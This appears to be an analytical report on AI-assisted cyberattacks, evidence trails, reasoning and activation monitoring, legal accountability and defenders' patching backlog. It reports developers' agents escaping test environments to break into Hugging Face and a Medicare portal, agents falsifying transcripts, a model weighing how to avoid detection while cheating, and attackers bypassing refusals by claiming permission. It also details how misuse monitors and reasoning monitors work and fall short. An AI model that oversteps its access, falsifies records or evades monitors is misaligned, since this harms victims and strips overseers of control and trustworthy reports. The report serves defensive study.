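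Anthropic has also sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity on its models using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and every observation fitted an existing category. But the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that directs a whole attack, so it can't be used to measure how much human work the model replaced.

Anthropic believes AI has lowered the labour and skill needed for each campaign while leaving the potential payoff about the same, which makes some previously marginal targets worth attacking. This is the long-tail argument from economic theory, here made by a company that has observed real attackers. The claim is still a judgement, because Anthropic gives no costs per campaign. Anthropic also cautions that how autonomous an attack is and how much harm it does are separate matters, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

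All of these attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no cyberattacks that used Mythos or Fable, its strongest models, so the cases may understate what attackers could do with the models that score highest on the benchmarks.

### Patches turned into attacks

As of September 2026, Google had not seen anyone run a whole attack without human help, CyberInsider reported. Its analysts had found an exposed server containing an AI system for scouting targets and more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. SiliconANGLE described another case from the same period, in which an intruder used a coding chatbot and written instructions to run a credential-stealing campaign from inside a victim's cloud. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, traced the campaign.

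Two months later, Google had found its first case of a fully automated attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It watches for patches to widely used software, compares the code before and after each patch, drafts an exploit and runs it against targets. The comments in exploit_agent's code are in Russian, and the victims included French media, entertainment and education sites. Google did not name a group or state as responsible.

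Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the system's operators had left it on an exposed server with data from victims. The system combined leading models with models the operators hosted themselves. No provider could have recorded what the self-hosted models did, so outsiders could learn about that part only because the operators had left the server exposed.

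The system exploited N-days, and Google thinks attackers may find these a more efficient use of AI than zero-days because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine. That agrees with Anthropic's tests, where exploiting known Linux flaws took far fewer runs than finding the unknown one in OpenBSD. But the system ran every draft against live targets, and Google says that such unrestrained systems leave noisy traces and are, for now, easier to detect. An attacker who tested drafts on a private copy first would need more preparation but make fewer failed attempts that the target could log.

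Many AI-written exploits also don't work. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most failed, and AI had probably written many of them. A count of published exploit code is therefore a poor measure of how many working exploits exist.

### What attackers asked for

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save logs of the user's prompts on the user's machine. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected a large set of these logs from attackers' computers. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, reports that some of the users wrote malicious software, others scaled up criminal campaigns, and many looked for vulnerabilities, including for the rewards that companies pay for reporting them.

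The models' safeguards did little to stop attackers. Talos found that a simple claim to have permission was usually enough to get around refusals, and it saw no sophisticated tricks. One user switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected to helping someone who was flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had built the tools.

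Talos found that skill still made a large difference. Novices got programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experienced users pushed the models to produce sophisticated tools. AI can help beginners a lot and still help experts more, so this finding is compatible with the heading in Anthropic's September report, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Talos compared users with each other, while Anthropic compared today's attackers with those of a year earlier.

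The gap may also depend on which model is used. Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit from Claude Mythos Preview overnight, whereas the Talos logs come from people using commercially available tools.

Prompt logs record what users asked for in their own words, and Talos could compare several companies' products, which a provider can't do from its own records alone. But the sample includes only users who left their logs on machines Talos could access. It probably misses more careful attackers, who may well be more skilled too, so the logs can't show what share of all attackers are novices.

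### How exploitation can take less than no time

Researchers can also look for AI's effect in how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its patch comes out. Mandiant's annual average for 2025 was about minus seven days, meaning that exploitation came about a week before the patch on average (Kutscher, 2026). The figure is from *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

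A negative time means that attackers used the flaw before a patch existed. A few long-running zero-days can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days and the median three days. Kutscher takes the reported mean to show that attackers routinely strike before a patch is out, which may well be true, but the mean alone is not enough to establish it.

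Several groups may also exploit one flaw at different times. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. If we measure the time from the patch to the first attack, the result for that flaw is negative, even though more of the groups exploited it after the patch.

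xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, collects Mandiant's averages since 2018, though it mislabels them as medians. The table sets them beside the yearly number of zero-days exploited in real attacks, from SafeBreach's *AI & The Vulnerability Lifecycle* (2026).

| Year | Mean days from patch to exploitation | Zero-days exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 | – |
| 2020 | 44 | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 | 84 in 2021, 80 in 2022 |
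| 2023 | 5 | 98 |
| 2024 | −1 | 76 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 90 |

The average fell by 70 days in total, 58 of them by 2023. AI can't have caused much of that earlier drop, because even in early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't write exploits for little-used browser extensions. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures.

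The average is also a poor measure of what AI seems to do best, which is building N-day exploits from patches. These exploits always come after the patch, so building them faster can bring the average closer to zero but can't make it negative. Only zero-days can do that, and attackers exploited about as many of them in 2025 as in 2021.

The security company Rapid7 instead measures how long a flaw takes to enter CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. According to its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The times include any delay before CISA lists a flaw, so quicker listing would also shorten them. The figures support Mandiant's finding that exploitation is speeding up but don't show why.

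The figures for 2026 are stronger evidence that AI is having an effect. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If the monthly number varied randomly around 11, fewer than one month in 400 would reach 22. But attackers often use several flaws together, which makes high months more common than that. The count also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so it rises when defenders look harder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation.

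In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software that had not yet been disclosed. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that investigators believe relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organizations. The case is good evidence that AI can make exploitation fast, but it doesn't show how long the same attackers would have taken without AI.

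Writing exploits faster may not help attackers much where organizations are slow to fix flaws. According to xm4ch1ne, organizations take roughly 48 to 76 days to fix serious ones. Even at 48 days, an attacker who needs five days to write an exploit has about six weeks to use it, and writing it in one day would add only four more days.

### Break-ins by developers' own models

In 2026, some AI models broke into real systems without an outside attacker directing them. In the best-known case, recounted by Biasini, OpenAI was testing models with deliberately relaxed safeguards. The models escaped the test environment, combined real flaws and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins from its own security tests between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)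 concludes that the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A victim's logs could show the break-in but could hardly show how the models had interpreted their surroundings.

Even when a developer runs the model itself, the victim may not hear about a break-in for months. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that nobody told the government until September. The portal's owner could not act on OpenAI's records in the meantime, whether the delay was in noticing the breach or in reporting it.

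A victim can also lose its own evidence during a delay that long. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs and warns that it is too short for some espionage cases, in which intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim was first to detect the intrusion only 52% of the time, and otherwise learned of it from someone outside the organization.

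### Attacks that leave no record

The known cases are a biased sample because some attackers are more likely to be found than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups use hosted models and another 100 run open-weight models on their own computers. If providers discover 30% of the first set and outsiders discover 2% of the second, the public hears of 30 hosted cases and two open-weight ones. Hosted models would then seem to account for almost all AI-assisted attacks, even though only half the groups use them.

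Providers further narrow the sample when they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. It can also see only the use of its own models, and it may at first suspect the wrong person. The French-speaking activist, for example, used stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners.

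When someone develops an exploit on a private machine with an open-weight model, the finished exploit may be the first thing anyone else sees. Investigators can then tell what it does, but may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, how many runs failed or what the search cost. The criminals' two-factor exploit was easy to link to AI because its code still had the marks of a language model. An exploit without such marks might never be counted in statistics on AI-developed exploits.

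The cases therefore show the minimum that attackers have done with AI. At least one attacker has exploited a previously undocumented flaw against real victims, using an exploit developed with AI, and at least one group has automated every step from patch to attack. A rise in reported cases could mean that attackers are using AI more, that investigators are looking harder, or both. A lack of reports about AI-written exploits for browsers or operating systems is weak evidence that nobody has them, because groups able to build such exploits are likely to be careful and can do most of the work offline.

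## What can be observed when the reasoning is not written down

An attack can leave records with the target, with the model provider, and on the attacker's own machines. The target's logs never contained the model's reasoning, so the target loses almost nothing when a model stops writing its reasoning out. The provider and any later investigators lose the text that explained what the agent was trying to do. If the attacker used a hosted model, they still have substantial evidence, because the agent's commands, their results and the finished exploit all pass through the provider's systems.

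### Who can see which search

The table assumes that everyone keeps their records and that an investigator can get access to them.

| Observer | Live search | Offline search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Each attempt that its systems log | Nothing until someone uses the exploit | Nothing, except any live actions that follow |
| Provider of a hosted model | The request, written reasoning, tool calls and results | The same as for live search | The request, tool calls and results, but no text about the options the model rejected |
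| Investigator afterwards | The target's logs and the provider's records | The provider's records, or files on the attacker's machines | The same records without the rejected options, and the model's internal activity if the text and the model both survive |

Suppose an agent considers ten ways to exploit a flaw, rejects eight by reasoning and tests the other two on a private copy of the software. One works, and the attacker uses it. The target sees only that attack, whether or not the agent wrote out its reasoning. The provider's records contain the two tested ideas and their tests in either case, but they include the eight rejected ideas only if the agent wrote them down.

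If the agent had run both tests on the target itself, the target could have logged a failed attempt before the successful one. Internal search removes that warning only if the model's judgement is good enough to rule out the failing test without running it.

With an open-weight model, there may be no provider. Even if the model writes down all ten ideas, they stay in a file on the attacker's computer, where only an investigator who gets hold of that computer can read them. Internal search therefore removes the least evidence in cases where outsiders already had the least.

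An investigator might be the police, a security firm the victim hired, or a curious outsider. Some can get a provider's records, while others have to work from what the attack left behind. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. Independent researchers discovered it months later, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes trace an attack to a model without the developer's help.

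### Why written reasoning became evidence

A log of tool calls can show that an agent opened a file. The agent's chain of thought may also show why, such as to look for a password. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading this reasoning gives developers a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. The paper's co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations.

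They argue that developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer and mostly leave its reasoning text alone. Training therefore puts more pressure on the model to keep an objectionable plan out of its answer than out of its reasoning. Models that misbehaved in tests had often written phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" beforehand.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's plans might appear in text. On hard tasks, the model needs the text as working memory because it can reason only so far without writing anything down. People can normally read that text because models learn to write from human language. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit, even when it doesn't need to.

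If a model needs to write in order to plan an attack, a trace with no sign of planning is some evidence that it did not plan one, although the incriminating part of the reasoning could still be missing. The trace is very weak evidence if the model writes only out of habit. Korbak and colleagues warned that clean reasoning is not strong evidence of safety and that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models improved.

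They also thought the AI systems of 2025 were unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, and expected that any system that could would rely on elaborate planning. The first judgement is out of date after GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy. The second may still be right, since those runs lasted many hours, but their length doesn't show how much of the planning took place in text.

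Official testing reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. The paper reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are declining, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to keep their reasoning informative made them easier to monitor in a range of settings, whether or not their reasoning had already become less useful. The paper distinguishes between text that lacks the relevant information, text that nobody can understand, and clear text that a monitor misjudges. A better monitor can fix the last problem but can't recover information that was never in the text. It is still unknown whether the improvement would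 survive further training or deliberate evasion.

Written reasoning also helps only if somebody reads it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said that its current monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the monitor wasn't running at the time. Nobody can fully check OpenAI's estimate, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but a day's warning would have been very useful. In this case the evidence existed but nobody read it, which is a different problem from search that happens inside the model.

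The same text later became the main evidence for investigators. Staff from Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' shared message board. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications.

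An agent's written reasoning can be very revealing, but an investigator would want to compare it with records that the agent could not edit, such as the target's logs.

### What the provider still has

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By this definition, a model that writes down no reasoning can still be fairly easy to monitor.

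The provider of a hosted model can see the user's request, the agent's tool calls, the code it ran, the finished output, the amount of use and the account details. This is true even when the agent's tools run on the customer's own computer. The model must write a command to open a file or start a program, and it receives the result as text, so both pass through the provider.

The request is often the clearest sign of purpose, but users can lie about who they are. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign claimed to be testing defences, and its tasks looked harmless one at a time. Usage volume and account history can link such tasks. Tool calls can also show which program an agent studied and whether it was working on a private copy or somebody's live server.

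*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a check that Anthropic runs on whole conversations. After each reply, the system gives the model a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. The model records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and it adds a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

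On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those the classifier labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

These rates measure agreement with another automated system, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't count as an error. They also combine all kinds of harm, and exploit development may be easier or harder to recognize than the average. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for conversations with and without written reasoning. The check would probably be somewhat less accurate without written reasoning, but it could still assess the request and the reply.

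Even a 1% false-positive rate produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the 78% and 1% rates apply. Out of a million conversations, the check would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful, and a provider would need the urgency scores to decide which to read first.

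Looking at accounts instead of single conversations would help a good deal. If the provider investigated an account whenever at least three of its last five conversations were flagged, it would catch 93% of accounts that had five harmful conversations and investigate about one in 100,000 harmless accounts.

That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they aren't. A professional security tester who asks about exploits every day might trigger a flag every day. A provider can use account history to decide whom to look at more closely, but often can't use it to distinguish a criminal from a tester.

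### Exploits have to be run

Even when a model searches for an exploit without writing down its reasoning, a provider may still be able to observe the exploit's development. The exploit is code that the model has to write out, and the code has to run before anyone knows that it works. Exploits depend on exact details of the target program, and first drafts often fail, so an agent usually runs many tests and revises its code between them.

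In the runs that Lu and Chen measured, reasoning about the flaw took less than a fifth of the tokens, so most of the trace would remain if that reasoning were not written down, including the files the agent read and the tests it ran. A provider may be able to stop an attempt without seeing the tests, since OpenAI's filters stopped most of GPT-5.5's ExploitGym attempts before the agent had used any tools. But the requests in that benchmark are openly for exploits, and a real attacker might not state that aim.

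The argument is weaker when attackers test the exploit where the provider can't see it. Someone can ask a hosted model for code, run it on a private machine and never report the result. The provider then has the request and the code but doesn't know whether the exploit works or who its target is. But without the test results, the hosted model can't correct its mistakes, so the attacker needs a person or another model to do it.

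When an open-weight model both writes and tests an exploit, the exploit still has to run, but nobody else is monitoring it. The argument therefore applies only to hosted agents that do both.

The remaining records also don't establish what the exploit was for. A tester checking a company's browser and a criminal preparing to attack it would both load a private copy, write an exploit and run it until it worked, so their tool calls could be nearly identical. Written reasoning sometimes included the purpose, particularly when the model had inferred it from context. Without that text, a provider can still often tell that somebody is developing an exploit, but has to judge the purpose from the request, the account and what happens next.

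### Reading a model's internal activity

When a model searches internally without writing out its reasoning, researchers can still measure its activations. These are long lists of numbers that the model produces while computing each token, and they represent what it has worked out so far. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, try to find out what these numbers mean.

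Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences. The method uses three copies of a model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second receives an activation from the first and writes a description of it. The third receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

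The method has turned up things that the models did not write down. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested 16% of the time, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a set of ordinary programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. This difference is reassuring, because if the method invented suspicions at random, they would have appeared just as often in real conversations.

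In a harder trial, Anthropic trained a small model to have a hidden motive and asked automated auditors to discover it. Auditors that could read the descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools, so even the better auditors usually failed. None of these tests involved looking for exploit development.

The descriptions can also be wrong, and they sometimes mention phrases that appear nowhere in the conversation. A reader can catch such errors by checking the conversation, but has no equally simple check for a false claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. The researchers used other methods to confirm the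 findings in their case studies. Anthropic also looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and puts little trust in any single one.

Compute also limited the method, at least in May. Each activation took hundreds of tokens to describe. At 300 tokens per description, a monitor that read one activation for every token an agent wrote would need 300 million tokens of descriptions for a run with a million tokens of output. Anyone using the method at scale would have to choose which activations to read.

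In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its text, so monitors that read only the text will catch less. A provider could reasonably use descriptions of activations to choose which cases to examine, but these descriptions can be wrong, so they would be weak grounds for an accusation.

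Investigators can use the same tools after an incident, even if nobody recorded the activations, because running the saved text through the same model produces nearly the same activations. They need the complete text, including any withheld reasoning, and the exact model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

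Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report and concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the model's internals. Henry thinks they could have been read, which may be a little optimistic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models doing long, complex tasks, and this incident involved such a model and such a task.

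If an attacker used an open-weight model, an investigator can download the model but lacks the text needed to reproduce its internal activity, because that text is on the attacker's computer.

### Accountability and intent

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make their systems harder to scrutinize in order to make them more capable. They describe the break-in at Hugging Face as a "conspiracy" by OpenAI's agents that lasted several days. Legally, a conspiracy requires an agreement and a shared purpose, and in this case the evidence for both came largely from what the agents had written. Someone with only Hugging Face's logs could have identified a series of intrusions, but would have found it much harder to tell whether the agents had planned them together.

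The argument has some force because the law often treats the same act differently depending on the state of mind behind it, as when a program enters a stranger's server by accident rather than because its operator sent it there. If no one can read the model's reasoning, the company that runs it can call any break-in an unforeseeable accident, and the victim has little evidence to dispute that.

One reply is that courts seldom have access to anyone's thoughts, so they routinely infer intent from conduct. A burglar's crowbar and floor plan, for example, can show intent without a written record of his thinking. In *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, mortoray (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI developers. The writer, a programmer without legal authority, says that laws against hacking generally require access or attempted access, a lack of permission, and intent. The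 first two are clear in the recent break-ins. On intent, mortoray argues that the break-ins were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, so the companies can't use the unpredictability of their systems as a defense.

This reply works well when a person uses a model to attack someone, because what matters then is the person's intent. The request, the choice of target and the use of the stolen data are all evidence of that intent, so it makes little difference to the case whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Evidence about a developer's choices is mainly in the company's own documents, which are also unaffected by searching inside the model.

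The step from foreseeable to intended is less convincing. Many legal systems treat ignoring a known risk as recklessness or negligence, which are lesser faults than intent. mortoray adds that someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still has the necessary intent. But a developer running a security test has permission to attack its own simulated network, so it isn't obvious that the developer had any unlawful intent to carry over to another system. Recklessness or negligence seems a more promising basis for holding a developer responsible, and neither requires proof of the model's reasoning.

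Unreadable reasoning is most damaging when an agent does something nobody instructed it to do and people need to know why. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An agent that misunderstood its instructions may leave the same log entries as one that understood and ignored them, but the two problems need different fixes. A court can hold the developer liable without knowing which happened, though the developer still needs to find out before running the model again.

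## What software owners and network defenders can do

Software owners and network defenders have never been able to read an attacker's reasoning, so their defences don't depend on it. They can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, install fixes sooner, choose designs that rule out whole kinds of flaw, and watch what intruders do inside a network. The main shortage is of people to check and fix the flaws that models find. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

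### Searching one's own code first

A model that can find flaws for attackers to exploit can also find them for defenders to fix. Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at writing patches. Carlini and colleagues didn't train it specifically to write exploits.

Even the exploits are useful to defenders, because they show which flaws are urgent. The model's exploit proved that a standard protection didn't cover the code containing the FreeBSD flaw. From the source code alone, the researchers might have assumed that the protection made the flaw harmless.

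An owner can also search for vulnerabilities before release, when no attacker has a copy. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that defenders use AI to check their own code and strengthen it before putting it into use.

But the owner has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 serious flaws and the owner finds and fixes 90. If an attacker's search has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

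That calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, the attacker will mostly find flaws the owner has already fixed, which is the best argument for searching first. The flaws found by different models overlap less. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each solved tasks that no other model did, so owners have good reason to search with several models and search again when a better one comes out.

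Attackers often need more than one vulnerability to compromise well-protected software. One of Mythos Preview's browser exploits combined four, and fixing any one of them would have broken the exploit until the attacker found a replacement.

### Found faster than fixed

As of April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models had found. The table compares the 2 November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with figures from late May.

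| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The April figure is a share of all candidates, so the comparable number is 1.7%, not 12%. Over those five months, Anthropic's models produced about 90 new candidates a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the flaws already reported. A flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, even though many users may not have installed it.

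People are the bottleneck at two stages, when findings are reviewed before reporting and when maintainers handle the reports. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce and assess findings before it reports them. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% of them valid, but only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without this independent check. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which sends volunteer projects unreviewed reports. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and that the service is for those that can keep up.

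Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, describes what this is like for maintainers in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Curl had asked to join, and on 5 November it received one email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. Stenberg complains that the reports are far too long and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

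Curl's 11% and the outside firms' 94% conflict less than they seem to, because the disagreement is mostly about whether a bug is a security problem. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The firms also count real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, and they review the most severe candidates first.

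The backlog therefore contains many flaws that no attacker would want, but also some serious ones. By May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, takes a harsher view of the whole effort. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard, which shows 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that the ledger went without an update from 22 May until early September, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

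VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. That may be right, but we would also expect few attacks if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

The increase in findings marked as duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Some duplicates may come from Anthropic's own overlapping runs, but if outsiders are finding these flaws independently, attackers can find them too.

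A large organization can handle far more bug reports. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send its Firefox findings in bulk, without validating each one first, and fixed most of the 112 reported bugs in the browser's next version. Mozilla pays a staff of browser engineers, while a small open-source project may depend on one or two volunteers. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Projects can use such money to hire reviewers, but the reviewers still need time to learn the code.

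Filtering helps too. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 per project.

Models can write the repairs too, but about half of AI-written security patches don't work, according to research that Bressers (2026) discusses with one of the researchers in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Stenberg found a few of the AI-written patches for curl almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

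Patches are harder to check automatically than exploits, because an exploit only has to work once, while a patch must close every route to the flaw without breaking any of the program's legitimate uses. If half the patches fail and nobody knows which half, a maintainer has to review them all.

### Patching before attackers read the patch

A patch shows attackers which lines were faulty, but turning that information into an exploit used to take skilled researchers days or weeks. For the known Linux flaws, Carlini and colleagues' model started with only the public catalogue number of each flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it.

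Open-source projects reveal even more, because they often repair their code in public before users can get the new version. Maintainers try to keep a serious flaw secret until the fix is ready, a practice called an embargo. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can now piece together an exploit from public clues, which makes embargoes less effective, and that projects must therefore patch and release faster (reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

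*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that never reached users because developers repaired the version they were working on but not the versions people had installed. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find, both for attackers and for the projects.

If an organization cut its time to fix a serious flaw from 48 days to seven, an attacker who writes an exploit in one day would have six days to use it instead of 47. Faster patching would remove most of the exposure even if the attacker's model is very quick, but it can't help against zero-days.

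Installing updates more often takes more staff time and makes systems somewhat less reliable. Suppose a company tests and installs updates once a month, each round takes 40 hours of work, and one round in 100 causes an outage (invented figures). That adds up to 480 hours a year and an outage about every eight years. Weekly rounds would take 2,080 hours a year and cause an outage about every two years. In practice the increase should be smaller, because each weekly round contains fewer changes to test. The company could also update a few machines first and stop if they fail, though this would leave the others exposed a little longer.

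Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates, fixes that install without a restart, and an end to reserving urgent releases for flaws that attackers are already using. These changes would make each round of patching easier, which matters because there are more patches to install. Anthropic reported in its first update on Project Glasswing that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already told organizations to get ready for a wave of patches that address decades of neglected technical problems.

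After two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the agency went further, advising IT teams to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organizations could patch everything that fast. Patching within hours makes most sense for systems exposed to the internet, where attackers can use a new exploit immediately, without first gaining a foothold.

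Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and two other financial regulators published recommended practices. These are not binding, so each firm still has to weigh the risk of an attack against the more familiar risk that an update will break something.

### Ruling out whole kinds of flaw

Fixing flaws one at a time doesn't stop programmers from writing new ones. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They check the code before it runs and halt the program if it reaches outside the memory set aside for its data.

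Anthropic's dashboard gives a rough idea of how much this would help. About 95 of the flaws it lists have public entries in the main vulnerability catalogue, and roughly two thirds of those are memory errors. The share across all software is probably lower, because the researchers concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to verify.

The remaining third includes some of the worst flaws on the list. One let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat, and another let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to prove their identity. One of the two flaws that VulnCheck knows attackers have exploited let strangers read the database behind the publishing software Ghost. Memory safety would not have prevented any of these three flaws.

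Programs in memory-safe languages still contain some unsafe code, in which programmers handle memory directly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in such code in software for running virtual machines, which has to do this to control hardware. A safe language therefore reduces the amount of code that needs the closest inspection but doesn't eliminate it. Rewriting old software also takes a long time, though Carlini and colleagues suggest using models to speed up the move to more secure systems.

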